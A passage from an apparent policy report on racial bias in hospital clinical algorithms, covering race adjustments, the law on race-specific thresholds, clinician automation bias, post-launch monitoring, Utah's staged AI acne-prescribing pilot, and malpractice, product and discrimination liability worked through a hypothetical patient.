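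### Whether removing race always helps

The case for removing race is clearer for the birth calculator. In 2021 its developers replaced race and ethnicity with a question about high blood pressure. *Reexamining the use of race in medical algorithms* (Kimani, 2024) gives an example in which the same patient's predicted chance of a vaginal birth is 48.2% with race and ethnicity in the formula and 64.5% without them. At the site with the 63% cut-off, that difference would decide whether she could attempt a vaginal birth. *Validation of the Revised Maternal-Fetal Medicine Units Network Vaginal Birth after Cesarean* (Syed, McFadden and colleagues, 2026) found that the two versions predicted success about equally well, and that the new one's predictions agreed better with observed rates. Race had therefore lowered some women's scores without making the tool noticeably better. Removing it may still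 change little in practice. DiMe reports that hospitals in New York made little use of the calculator, but that race often influenced how clinicians counselled women anyway.

Removing race from a clinical tool can also make it less accurate for Black patients. In *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities*, a model without race underestimated Black participants' risk of colorectal cancer, partly because it gave family history the same weight for everyone. A recorded family history was associated with about 74% higher odds of the disease among White participants but no increase among Black participants, whose family histories were less completely recorded. The absence of a recorded family history was therefore less reassuring for a Black patient. Including race improved calibration but barely improved how well the model ranked Black participants by risk,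 with the score for ranking rising from 0.608 to 0.611.

Whether to keep race in a formula therefore depends on what race stands in for and which decisions the result affects. If it stands in for missing family histories, collecting better histories would be a more lasting fix, but removing race before then could make Black patients miss out on screening. The choice is even harder for lung function tests, because doctors use them both to diagnose disease and to decide who can survive lung surgery. Removing a race adjustment that makes Black patients' lungs look healthier could lead to an earlier diagnosis for one patient and rule out an operation for another. A provider should compare the results with and without race at every threshold its clinicians act on.

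### Whether a race-specific correction is lawful

Suppose groups A and B are racial groups, and the hospital sends the rapid-response nurse at a score of 60 for group A and 52 for group B. If two patients both score 55, the nurse goes to the one in group B but not the one in group A, because of their race. US courts have not settled whether a hospital may do this.

The case against separate thresholds by race starts with Title VI and Section 1557, which forbid treating patients differently by race, even with good intentions. In *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (2023), the Supreme Court rejected race-conscious university admissions. It required a compelling purpose and a close fit between that purpose and the use of race, and criticised broad racial categories as imprecise. Since 1991, Congress has forbidden employers to use different cut-offs by race on employment tests. That law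 does not cover patients, but it shows how suspicious a separate threshold can look. In July 2026, HHS withdrew its permission for special consideration of race under Title VI.

A hospital would defend a separate threshold for group B by saying that its purpose is accuracy. If the score understates group B's risk, a single threshold gives equally sick patients unequal care, and a correction makes a given score represent the same risk in every group. The hospital would add that preventing deaths is a more important and more measurable purpose than a university's interest in a diverse student body. In 2024, HHS called the use of race as an input "highly suspect" but did not prohibit it. The defence needs solid evidence that the score is miscalibrated and that no race-neutral remedy would work. If the score is well calibrated, the defence fails, because a separate threshold would give patients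 at the same risk different care.

The closest precedents date from the pandemic, when some US states counted race or ethnicity as a risk factor when rationing Covid drugs. Utah and Minnesota stopped doing so in January 2022 amid legal threats. Federal courts dismissed challenges to New York's guidance because the plaintiffs had not shown that it injured them, so the courts did not decide whether the guidance was lawful.

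The kidney waiting-time policy is easier to defend, though only Black candidates can benefit, because it reverses a specific earlier use of race and requires a laboratory result showing that each patient lost waiting time. Leaving the harm uncorrected also carries legal risk. Law360's *Organ Network Says Kidney Race Bias Claims Can't Proceed* describes a proposed class action alleging that the network's contractor prolonged Black patients' waits by encouraging hospitals to use the old adjustment. The contractor responds that its policy did not specify how hospitals should calculate kidney function.

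Corrections by sex or age carry less legal risk, because the law more readily accepts clinical reasons for them. The 2021 equation for estimating kidney function still uses both.

A hospital can usually correct a tool's racial bias without making any patient's care depend on race, by fixing the cause for everyone. It can buy oximeters that work on dark skin, order blood tests on a schedule, change the label the tool is trained to predict, or lower the alert threshold for all patients. It would still use race to audit the results. Some lawyers argue that even a neutral measure is unlawful if an organisation adopts it to change racial outcomes, and in 2025 the Justice Department warned recipients of federal money against using neutral criteria as proxies for race. A federal appeals court took a more permissive view in 2023, when it upheld a Virginia school's race-neutral admissions policy,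 and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case. The hospital's records should therefore state the clinical reason for the change, such as the number of deteriorating patients the alert missed, and show that the change applies to every patient.

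## Checking the tool and its users after it goes live

A hospital has to monitor both the tool and the people who use it. In experiments, clinicians frequently follow bad advice, so their having the final say is a weaker safeguard against bias than hospitals and vendors often suggest. Even good advice can lead to unequal care if staff act on it more readily for some patients than for others.

### Whether clinicians catch biased advice

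Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested the assurance in an experiment that *JAMA* published in 2023. According to Malcom and Smith's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the university's account of the study, 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants diagnosed patients with acute respiratory failure from written cases. The survey covered 13 states, and each participant saw nine cases, according to The Hospitalist. For some of the cases, an AI model rated how likely the patient was to have pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. Without AI, the clinicians diagnosed correctly about 73% of the time. A reasonably accurate model raised this by 2.9 percentage points.

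The researchers had also deliberately trained some models to be biased, including one that gave a high probability of pneumonia to patients aged 80 or over. The biased models lowered the clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 percentage points, to about 62%. This loss was nearly four times the gain from a good model.

About half of the participants also saw an explanation, a heatmap showing which parts of the chest X-ray the model had relied on. The heatmap raised the gain from the accurate model to 4.4 points but did not help clinicians recover from the biased one. In the pneumonia example, it highlighted areas of low bone density. To recognise the bias from this, clinicians had to realise that low bone density is a sign of age and not of pneumonia.

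These were survey cases, so the clinicians could not examine anyone and no patient depended on the answer. They might take more care with real patients, but they would also have less time.

Radiologists made similar mistakes in a study by Dratsch and colleagues. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, calls it the clearest experimental estimate of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice despite contrary evidence. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. The least experienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. For the most experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. The researchers chose the error rate and simulated the product, so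 these numbers do not predict mistakes in practice. A bias that affects only a small group could be even harder to spot, because staff would see the tool succeed with most of their patients.

Other work also gives little reason to rely on explanations. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a test in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. AI predictions raised their accuracy from 82.5% to 87.7%. Adding a visual explanation raised it only to 88.5%, a further gain that could be due to chance. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* notes that explanations can increase trust in wrong advice. These findings weaken the case for exempting software from device review on the grounds that clinicians can inspect the basis for its recommendations, because clinicians may still miss faults in the reasoning they inspect.

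### Clinicians working with language models

Studies of language models have had more mixed results. In *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial*, Goh, Bunning and colleagues (2025) looked for differences by patient race and sex. Fifty US doctors each watched an actor describe chest pain. The actor was either a White man or a Black woman, assigned at random, and both read the same script. The doctors answered four questions, saw advice from GPT-4 and could then change their answers. Accuracy rose from 47% to 65% for the White man and from 63% to 80% for the Black woman, about 18 points in both groups.

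Both groups improved about equally, which is encouraging, but GPT-4's suggestions did not vary with the patient's stated race or gender, so the experiment cannot show whether doctors would have resisted biased advice. The advice also did not narrow the initial gap of 16 points in favour of the Black woman. An earlier study using the same videos had found bias among doctors, and Goh and colleagues suggest that their participants may have behaved differently because a researcher was watching. With one case and 25 doctors in each group, the trial could also have missed a moderate difference in how much the advice helped.

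In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, diagnoses suggested by language models helped less experienced doctors but not specialists, and the benefit shrank markedly when the models gave biased responses. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* reports a sign of overreliance among doctors who received suggestions while still questioning the patient.

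A trial in real clinics suggests otherwise. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared doctors' notes from consultations with and without the chatbot's help. A statistical classifier was barely better than chance at telling the two sets apart, and diagnoses, tests and treatment plans did not differ significantly. The paper presents this as compelling evidence that doctors did not simply adopt the chatbot's assessments. But the notes would also look alike if the chatbot mostly suggested what the doctors would have written anyway.

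The results conflict partly because the studies addressed different questions. Clinicians may use good advice sensibly in an ordinary clinic and still follow bad advice. A hospital cannot assume clinicians will correct a model that rates women's emergencies as less urgent, as some models did in *EQUITRIAGE*.

### Training staff

Staff training should cover the weaknesses that the hospital's own audit found, such as an alert's reliance on oximeter readings that may be falsely normal in patients with dark skin. A general warning that AI can be biased gives a nurse little to act on. Training should also include practice cases in which the tool is wrong. If the hospital scores staff on similar cases before and after the course, it can see whether they have become better at rejecting bad advice or just more suspicious of all advice.

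Hospitals can also change when clinicians see the output. A radiologist can record a provisional reading before seeing the software's, which gives the hospital an independent judgement to compare with it. This takes extra time, and it would make no sense for alerts meant to draw attention to a patient nobody is thinking about. For those alerts, showing the measurements behind the score is more useful, because *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that users defer to AI more when its output is hard to check. The same review finds that non-specialists and junior trainees more often agree with wrong advice, so new doctors and temporary staff need training before their first shift with the tool. Cohen and colleagues hold the institution responsible for training staff, setting thresholds and logging incidents.

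### How fair outputs lead to unequal care

Patients can receive unequal care even when a tool passes its subgroup audit, because care also depends on how staff respond to the output and whether patients can get to follow-up appointments. Nurses may dismiss alerts more often for patients who cannot describe their symptoms in English. Two patients may get the same referral, but one may be unable to take time off work to attend.

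Suppose a sepsis alert is equally sensitive in two groups. These invented figures follow 1,000 patients with sepsis from the alert to treatment, with percentages of all the sepsis patients in each group:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with sepsis | 800 | 200 |
| Alert fired | 560 (70%) | 140 (70%) |
| Staff accepted the alert | 504 (63%) | 105 (53%) |
| Antibiotics within three hours of an accepted alert | 448 (56%) | 84 (42%) |

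An audit of the model would find no gap in sensitivity. But staff dismissed 25% of the true alerts in group B and 10% in group A, and slower treatment after staff accepted an alert widened the difference. The final gap is 14 percentage points, with a 95% interval of roughly 6 to 22.

To build this table, an analyst joins the alert log to the treatment record. The log should show the patient, the time, the score, the model version, who saw the alert, how they responded and any reason they gave for dismissing it. The treatment record gives the time of the nurse's visit, the blood test or the first dose. Alerts that nobody answered need a separate category, because a system may record an override only when someone clicks a button.

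Raw override rates can differ between groups even when staff treat similar alerts alike. Suppose staff dismiss 50% of alerts with scores just over the threshold and 20% of those with high scores, regardless of group. If half of group A's alerts have high scores but only a fifth of group B's do, the override rates will be 35% for group A and 44% for group B. The analyst should therefore compare override rates for alerts with similar scores.

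Comparing patients on the same ward and shift also helps. If most group B patients are on an understaffed ward, nurses there may be dismissing alerts for all patients, and the remedy would be more nurses. The hospital should still report the overall gap, because group B patients wait longer whatever the reason.

Staff may be right to override an alert. If a tool overstates risk in one group, frequent overrides for that group could mean that staff are compensating for the bias. To check this, clinicians can review the charts of perhaps 30 patients from each group whose alerts were dismissed, and judge whether each patient needed help without knowing which group the patient belongs to.

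For a tool that refers patients for later care, the table should continue with appointments offered, booked and attended. Suppose 90% of group A and 60% of group B attend. Transport, evening clinics or a call from an interpreter might close that gap, but a better model will not.

### Drift

A model can become less accurate after launch, even if nobody alters it, when there is a change in the patients, the data or the way care is delivered. Such a change is called drift. For example, a laboratory may replace its equipment, or a hospital may take over a clinic. If the clinic's patients are mostly recent immigrants with short medical records, the model could perform badly for them while the hospital's overall accuracy figures barely change.

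The pandemic caused unusually abrupt drift. Finlayson and colleagues reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2021 that the University of Michigan's hospital had switched off Epic's sepsis alert in April 2020 because a change in its mix of patients was causing false alarms.

A language model can also change when its vendor updates it. ChatGPT gave Goh and colleagues consistent advice on their chest pain case until August 2023. When they repeated the prompts in May 2024, it sometimes recommended a stress test within two or three days instead of sending the patient to the emergency department. A hospital can detect such changes by rerunning a fixed set of test cases every month, including some that differ only in the patient's identity.

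### Why a successful alert looks worse

Once an alert is live, each deterioration it helps staff prevent looks like a false alarm in the records, and this can make the alert seem to work best for the group it helps least. Suppose a deterioration alert has a true sensitivity of 70% in both groups, but staff respond faster to alerts about group A. Early visits prevent deterioration in 40% of the group A patients who needed the alert and received it, and in only 10% of those in group B:

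| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who would deteriorate without the alert | 800 | 200 |
| Of these, flagged | 560 | 140 |
| Deteriorations prevented | 224 | 14 |
| Deteriorations recorded | 576 | 186 |
| Of these, flagged | 336 | 126 |
| Apparent sensitivity | 58% | 68% |

In general, if *s* is the true sensitivity and *e* is the share of flagged cases that staff prevent:

Apparent sensitivity = *s*(1 − *e*) / (1 − *se*)

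The records make the alert appear to work better for group B, although group B benefits far less. Retraining the model on these records would make the problem worse, because the model would then rate patients like those it flagged as fairly safe, much as the pneumonia model treated asthma as protective.

A hospital can track how many patients in each group deteriorate, whether or not the alert flagged them. If the rate falls from 8% to 5.8% among 10,000 patients in group A and from 5% to about 4.7% among 4,000 in group B, group A is benefiting more. Other changes in care could also affect these rates, so it helps to introduce the alert ward by ward and compare wards that have it with those still waiting. The hospital can also compare patients just above the alert threshold with those just below it, who have similar risks but get no alert. Withholding alerts at random would give the clearest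 answer, but it needs ethical approval and becomes hard to defend once there is good evidence that the alert saves lives.

### A monitoring routine

The routine should combine quick checks that need no outcomes with slower ones that do. These limits are only illustrative for a high-risk alert, and the committee should set its own before launch:

| What to compare between groups | How often | What triggers a review |
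|---|---|---|
| Alerts per 100 patients, and the share of patients without a score | Weekly | A change of a quarter from the group's usual level |
| Alerts dismissed or unanswered, at similar scores | Monthly | A gap of over 10 points two months running |
| Time to treatment, or follow-up completed | Quarterly | A gap of over 10 points in the past year's data |
| Sensitivity, false alarms, calibration and total outcomes | Yearly | A gap beyond the audit limit |
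| Reports from staff and patients | As they arrive | One serious injury, or several similar complaints |

Checking sensitivity every month would produce mostly noise. A group with 200 sepsis cases a year has about 17 a month, so a measured sensitivity of 70% would have a margin of error of about 22 percentage points. Frequent testing also causes false alarms. If a hospital tests one gap every month at the usual 5% significance threshold, it has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year even when the groups do not differ. Requiring two significant results in a row cuts this to about 3%, but confirming a real problem then takes at least a month longer.

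The hospital should repeat the subgroup audit after each vendor update, before the new version goes live if the contract allows. Running both versions on the same patients shows which patients the update affects. Suppose the old version caught 560 of 800 cases in group A and 140 of 200 in group B, and the new one catches 600 and 126. Overall sensitivity rises from 70% to 72.6%, but sensitivity in group B falls from 70% to 63%.

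Staff need a simple way to report concerns, preferably a button on the screen where the output appears. Patients seldom know that a tool influenced their care, so the hospital can ask whether they waited too long or felt that staff ignored their symptoms, and have someone check whether a tool was involved. It should ask these questions in the languages its patients speak. Few complaints from a group may mean that its members do not expect anyone to listen, so the hospital should use complaints to find problems and its records to estimate how common they are.

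The person with authority to suspend the tool needs written criteria for doing so. A serious injury plausibly linked to the tool, or a sudden loss of scores for one group, could justify suspending it the same day. A modest gap in a quarterly report would usually justify an investigation first. When the tool is suspended, staff should switch to the planned substitute, and the committee should decide what evidence would allow a restart.

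### Utah's acne prescriptions

A pilot in Utah shows how human review can shrink as a tool gains a record of success. In October 2026, the company Nolla Health began using AI to issue first prescriptions for mild to moderate acne. Patients fill in a questionnaire and scan their face from five angles. ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) sets out three stages:

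| Stage | Patients | Physician review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 100; at least four weeks | Two physicians approve every prescription before it is issued |
| 2 | Up to 500; at least eight weeks | A physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly |
| 3 | Later patients | A physician reviews 10% of prescriptions each month, and every case with an escalation or side effect |

To advance, the company needs 95% agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and the state's written approval. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* adds that the AI must not have missed any "hard stops", the rules that block a prescription or send the case to a physician. These rules apply to patients who are pregnant or have severe acne, among others. The company must report a severe adverse event within 24 hours. The AI then stops prescribing independently,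 and physicians again review every case.

The plan has clear advantages over an ordinary hospital launch. Oversight loosens only when results are good enough. The limits are public, and a serious failure restores full review. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) makes the company fully responsible for monitoring and allows outside auditors to examine de-identified data.

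An obvious check is to compare the model's accuracy across skin tones. Redness, one sign of inflamed acne, is harder to see on dark skin, so a model that relied on redness could underestimate the severity of acne in patients with dark skin. A severe case might then not trigger the hard stop that sends such cases to a physician.

The office's public documents contain little about such checks. Its *Frequently Asked Questions* lists agreement rates, hard stops, escalations and complaints among the things companies report, but does not mention results by skin tone or any other patient group. *Regulatory Relief for AI-in-Healthcare Products*, the office's application form, covers vulnerable populations and effects on health equity but does not name skin tone. A requirement to compare results across skin tones should appear in the safety protocol, Schedule B of the agreement, where detailed requirements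 belong. Nolla's medical adviser told KSL, in *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*, that the company had tested more than 10,000 cases before launch, but that total does not show how many involved dark skin.

An overall target of 95% agreement could hide much lower agreement in a small group of patients. It allows five disagreements in the first 100 patients. If ten of those patients had dark skin, all five disagreements could be among them, and the AI would pass with 50% agreement in that group. The last stage would reveal even less, because a random 10% of 1,000 prescriptions would include only about two patients from a group that made up 2% of the total. The state could ask the company to record skin tone from the face scans and have physicians review every prescription for patients with the darkest skin until there were enough reviews to judge agreement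 in that group.

Physicians' agreement with the AI is also an imperfect measure of its accuracy. If they see the AI's prescription before making their own judgement, automation bias could raise the agreement rate. They may also make the same error as the AI if they rely on the same photographs. A dermatologist who has not seen the AI's assessment should therefore examine some patients in person, and the company should compare how well the acne clears in each group.

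### Staff time and alert fatigue

Monitoring one high-risk alert might take an analyst two days a quarter, or 64 hours a year. Reading 60 charts twice a year, at 15 minutes each, would take clinicians another 30 hours. In the sepsis example, raising the rate of prompt treatment in group B from 42% to 56% would mean 28 more patients treated promptly each year. The 94 hours of monitoring would be worthwhile if they led to that change, but many reviews will find no gap, and fixing a gap takes more resources than finding it.

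Monitoring every tool this way would overwhelm a governance team. With 20 tools, five measures and four comparisons between groups, the team would get 400 results a month, about 20 of which would look significant by chance. Staff would soon stop investigating significant results. It is better to check one or two measures closely for each high-risk tool and to review low-risk tools yearly or when someone complains.

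Clinical staff already see more warnings than they can use. Van der Sijs and colleagues found in a 2006 review that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of drug safety alerts. They could easily dismiss a pop-up warning that a score may be less accurate for a particular patient. Where possible, the hospital should remove the cause of the inaccuracy or change who receives the alert. Kaiser Permanente in Northern California, for example, had nurses screen deterioration alerts remotely and contact ward staff when a patient needed attention. Such a team protects ward staff from false alarms, but the hospital should also check whether the team dismisses alerts more often for some groups of patients.

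Human review is weakest when wards are busiest. Cohen and colleagues propose a "High-Load Safety Mode" for these surges. It would automatically constrain outputs driven mainly by a patient's age, leave the final decision to the clinician and log the event for later review. The idea is theoretical, and a hospital would have to test it before relying on it because a fixed rule could suppress a valid warning about an older patient. A simpler precaution is to analyse overrides from the busiest shifts separately, since a yearly average can hide what happens on them.

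## Who is liable when a biased tool harms a patient

Even a hospital that tests and monitors its tools may be sued when one of them misses a patient. In the United States, the patient can sue the clinician, the hospital and the vendor. The patient's best claim will often be that the hospital was negligent in choosing or monitoring the tool. A discrimination claim addresses the bias most directly, but when the alleged discrimination is racial, it is usually the hardest claim to win.

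The claims are easiest to compare for a single patient. Mrs Grant, a hypothetical patient, is a 58-year-old Black woman in hospital with pneumonia. The deterioration alert on her ward catches 70% of White patients who deteriorate but only 55% of Black patients who do. The hospital's audit found this gap in March, but the committee decided to wait for the vendor's next update, and nobody told the ward staff. One night in October, an oximeter shows Mrs Grant's oxygen level as 95% when it is 88%. Her score stays below the alert threshold, so the system does not page the rapid-response nurse. By morning she is in intensive care with a brain injury that will prevent her from working again.

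### Malpractice by the clinician

To win a malpractice claim, Mrs Grant must prove that the clinician owed her a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused her injury. *Risk and liability in the deployment of AI systems for surgery*, a 2026 white paper, defines the standard of care as the skill and care that a reasonably competent practitioner in the same specialty would provide in similar circumstances. Mrs Grant's lawyer does not need to explain the algorithm to show a breach. If Mrs Grant was confused and breathing fast, a competent nurse would have called for help whether or not the alert fired.

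The nurse would probably argue that the oxygen reading looked normal, the alert did not go off and nobody had warned the ward that either could be wrong. This is a good defence if the patient's other signs were ambiguous, and the hospital's audit strengthens it by showing that managers knew of the problem and did not tell the ward. If the hospital had trained staff to doubt normal readings in patients with dark skin, the nurse would find it harder to explain why nobody checked an arterial sample.

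The tool leaves a trace in the patient's record when it issues an alert, but may leave none when it doesn't. Unless the hospital logs every score and its inputs, neither side can tell how close Mrs Grant's score came to the alert threshold or what kept it below.

Clinicians can face claims whichever way they respond to a tool. As *Augmentation or erosion?* points out, a doctor who follows wrong advice may be liable for the misdiagnosis, and one who rejects correct advice may be liable for ignoring available information. Experiments with mock jurors suggest that a clinician is safer with the tool's support. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, asked 1,202 US adults to imagine that they were jurors. A chemotherapy dose had harmed a cancer patient, and her doctor had consulted the hospital's AI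 system before choosing it. The participants rated how reasonable the doctor's decision was on a scale from 1 to 7:

| Dose the doctor gave | AI had recommended it | AI had recommended the other dose |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 5.45 | 5.03 |
| Non-standard | 5.16 | 4.74 |

The AI's support raised the average rating by 0.42 points for either dose. The researchers also tested 248 German physicians, because German courts rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts. When the AI recommended the standard dose, the physicians gave 6.03 to a doctor who accepted the advice and 5.31 to one who rejected it.

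A 2025 study by Bernstein and colleagues in *NEJM AI* is closer to the case of a silent alert. Its mock jurors considered a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed. About 56% sided with the patient when no AI was involved, 50% when the AI had also missed the bleed, and 73% when the AI had found it. A silent alert may therefore give the nurse a little protection, while an alert she ignored would count heavily against her.

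In both experiments, people gave individual opinions on a written case, whereas real jurors hear witnesses and argue with one another. The participants were not told that the tool was biased. Jurors who learned that the hospital knew its alert missed more Black patients might forgive the nurse and blame the hospital.

### The hospital's liability for its staff and for its own decisions

Under vicarious liability, an employer is liable for its employees' negligence at work. If the nurse was negligent, Mrs Grant can claim from the hospital without showing that its managers did anything wrong. If she blames a doctor, the hospital may reply that the doctor was an independent contractor, as many US hospital doctors are. Courts often reject this defence when the patient reasonably believed that the doctor worked for the hospital.

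A vicarious liability claim fails if no person was careless. The medical review *Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Imaging* raises the possibility of treating the software as a subordinate whose mistakes the hospital must answer for, which would avoid this problem. Berz (2026), in *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI*, objects that AI systems are not employees but proprietary tools controlled by distant companies. Berz's view fits existing law better, because vicarious liability depends on a wrong by someone who can owe a duty.

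Mrs Grant has a stronger claim that the hospital itself was negligent. Many states require hospitals to take reasonable care over their equipment and procedures. She must prove that a reasonable hospital would have acted differently and that this would have prevented her injury. In *Washington v. Washington Hospital Center* (1990), the highest court of the District of Columbia upheld a verdict for a woman who suffered brain damage under anaesthesia. The hospital had not supplied a carbon dioxide monitor, and the jury had heard that other hospitals already used such monitors.

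Bias testing could become part of the standard of care in the same way, since most US hospitals with predictive AI already test at least some of their models for bias. Mrs Grant's lawyer could cite this practice and the Joint Commission and CHAI guidance. The federal duties to identify and mitigate discrimination may help her case less, because a 2015 act of Congress provides that standards under the Affordable Care Act do not establish the standard of care in malpractice cases.

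The hospital would argue that it ran an audit when others did not, that no authority has set a maximum gap, and that an alert with 55% sensitivity is better than none. It would have a good case if the committee had compared its options and protected patients while it waited. But the committee could easily have told nurses to double-check normal oxygen readings in patients with dark skin. Courts weigh the size and seriousness of a risk against the burden of preventing it, and a hospital can rarely justify omitting a simple precaution against brain damage.

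The vendor's secrecy is only a small obstacle to this claim, because the hospital's own scores and patient records show the gap, and its minutes show who knew about it. Since the hospital holds this data, it could not easily blame the vendor for not knowing about the gap if it never ran an audit.

### Proving that the bias caused the injury

Mrs Grant has to connect a statistic about a group to her own injury. Of every 100 Black patients who deteriorate, the alert misses 45. If it worked as well as it does for White patients, it would miss 30. Assuming that this fairer alert would still catch everyone the present one catches, it would also catch 15 of the 45 missed patients, so there is a one in three chance that it would have caught Mrs Grant. If early treatment prevents this kind of injury in 60% of patients, the chance that the fairer alert would have spared her is 20% (⅓ × 0.6), but a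 US court normally requires more than 50%.

Evidence about her own case could change the result. If an expert reruns the alert with her true oxygen level and the score crosses the threshold, accurate data would almost certainly have brought the nurse. The chance that the patient would have avoided the injury then rises to about 60%, which is enough. The hospital can do this calculation only if it has kept the score, the inputs and the version of the software, and it may need the vendor's help.

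Some states allow patients to claim for a lost chance of a better outcome, even when that chance was below 50%. If the injury is valued at $2 million, a lost 20% chance of avoiding it would be worth $400,000 in those states, while other states would award nothing.

The vendor's secrecy matters more when the cause of harm is less obvious than a faulty oxygen reading. *Governing Artificial Intelligence in Radiology*, a 2025 review, notes that courts may struggle to establish what caused an error if nobody can explain the system's decision. Glenn Cohen, a Harvard law professor quoted in Medical Brief, expects patients to have trouble getting information about how a tool works. He adds that the parties may blame one another or have already shifted liability between themselves by contract.

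US courts can order defendants to hand over relevant documents before trial, a process called discovery. Trade secrets do not prevent this, because a judge can limit who sees them. *Lokken v. UnitedHealth* concerns the use of an algorithm called nH Predict by an insurer rather than a provider. In 2025 a federal court dismissed much of the case but let contract claims continue, which allowed discovery about the proprietary tool. But discovery is expensive, and a patient must first state a plausible claim.

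Berz argues that English courts can draw conclusions against a party that fails to preserve or disclose information within its control. US federal courts have less freedom to do this when electronic records are lost. They may tell a jury to assume that the records were unfavourable only if the party that lost them meant to keep them from the other side, but they can order milder remedies for carelessness.

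### Product liability of the vendor

To hold the vendor liable, Mrs Grant would argue that the alert's design was defective, or that the vendor failed to warn of its weakness, and that this caused her injury. The vendor may reply that the alert is not a "product". US courts developed product liability law for physical goods, and they have disagreed about how far it covers software. In 2025 a federal court in Florida allowed product claims over the design of the Character.AI chatbot to proceed. Martin Hilbert, a professor at the University of California, Davis, told Axios that US courts increasingly hold AI companies responsible for what their systems do (Bettelheim, 2026, *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes*).

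In many states, a patient making a design claim must also prove that the vendor could reasonably have designed a safer product. Cohen considers this a serious barrier, since outsiders know little about how the tool works. But patients can sometimes prove this without the source code. For the care-management algorithm, the finding that a different label removed most of the bias is close to proof of a safer design. In Mrs Grant's case, an expert might show that the alert could have used breathing rate to flag a normal oximeter reading as doubtful.

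A claim that the vendor failed to warn is simpler, but the hospital's audit weakens it. In many states, the maker of a medical product can meet its duty to warn by warning clinicians instead of the patient. The vendor will argue that a warning would have changed nothing, because the hospital knew about the gap from March and did nothing. The claim would be much stronger if Mrs Grant had fallen ill before the audit.

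The vendor can also argue that the clinician makes the decision. Bettelheim describes *Sampson v. HeartWise Health Systems* (2023), a wrongful-death case in Alabama over a screening tool for heart abnormalities. The developer escaped liability because its licence left final medical decisions to doctors. That argument is less convincing when the tool gives no alert, because the clinician then has no recommendation to review.

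FDA review sometimes protects a vendor from lawsuits. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that the agency's most demanding form of approval blocks most state-law claims about a device's safety. Most AI devices reach the market by an easier route that gives vendors much less protection, and vendors get none for an alert the FDA has never reviewed.

Much of the available guidance comes from cases about ordinary software errors, not bias. In a 2024 article in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, Mello and Guha reviewed more than 800 US tort cases involving software and found that patients often struggled to identify the specific flaw that had hurt them. Proving bias takes another step, because one patient's record cannot show that a tool performs worse for a group.

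### Discrimination claims

Mrs Grant could also sue the hospital under Title VI or Section 1557. She would have to show that the hospital treated her differently because of race, or persuade a court that Section 1557 also covers unintended harm. The hospital would answer that it applied the same alert and threshold to everyone, for a clinical purpose.

*Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001) allows individuals to sue under Title VI only for intentional discrimination, so a patient cannot sue under it over a biased tool's effects alone. Martha Sandoval sued because Alabama gave its driving test only in English, which she said had a discriminatory effect on people born abroad. The Supreme Court assumed that the Title VI regulations prohibited such effects, but held that only the government could enforce that prohibition. HHS removed the effects provisions from its own regulations in 2026, so its officials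 no longer enforce them either. The reasoning in *Sandoval* also makes it doubtful that a patient can sue merely because a hospital failed to identify or mitigate risks under section 92.210.

Courts disagree about whether Section 1557 protects patients more than older civil rights laws do. In *Rumble v. Fairview Health Services* (2015), a trial judge in Minnesota thought that Congress probably wanted one standard for every protected characteristic, which could let a patient use the most favourable of the existing standards. Other courts apply the standard of whichever older law covers the characteristic, as the Sixth Circuit did in *Doe v. BlueCross BlueShield of Tennessee* (2019), a disability case. If this approach prevails, Mrs Grant must prove that the discrimination was intentional.

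A disabled patient may have a stronger claim, depending on where she lives. In the Tennessee case, the court held that the disability law does not allow claims based only on unintended effects. But in *Doe v. CVS Pharmacy* (2020), the Ninth Circuit let people with HIV proceed with a claim that a drug plan's neutral rules denied them meaningful access to their benefits. The Supreme Court agreed to review that decision, but the parties withdrew the case in 2021. A patient in California whose disability lowers her triage score could therefore have a claim that a similar patient in Tennessee does not.

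Even a patient who wins may receive little money. Jane Cummings, who is deaf and legally blind, sued a Texas physiotherapy provider that had refused her a sign-language interpreter. In *Cummings v. Premier Rehab Keller* (2022), the Supreme Court held that victims cannot recover damages for emotional distress under these laws. It compared federal funding to a contract and reasoned that recipients would not expect to owe such damages for breaking one. *Barnes v. Gorman* (2002) had already excluded punitive damages on similar grounds. Mrs Grant might still recover her financial losses, but her negligence claim already covers those.

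She could ask the court to order the hospital to correct the alert, but to get the order she would have to show that the alert is likely to harm her again. A patient with a chronic illness who is often on the ward could show this more easily.

The vendor's secrecy and the hospital's silence do the most damage to discrimination claims. Mrs Grant knows only that nobody came in time. She needs the audit to suspect discrimination, but if her complaint contains no facts that suggest it, a judge may dismiss the case before she can obtain the audit through discovery. Published audits by outside researchers therefore help patients as well as hospitals.

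### Whether it is safer not to know

A hospital's lawyers may worry that an audit will become evidence against it. Before March, Mrs Grant's hospital could say that it had not known about the gap. Now a report and minutes prove that it did. But a hospital that never checks for bias may be negligent for that reason, since negligence depends on what it should have known as well as what it knew.

| What the hospital does | Exposure in negligence | Exposure in discrimination |
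|---|---|---|
| Never audits | High if similar hospitals audit, and the gap continues | No proof of knowledge, but it may breach its federal duties |
| Audits and corrects the gap | Lowest: fewer injuries and a record of care | Low, if the correction itself is lawful |
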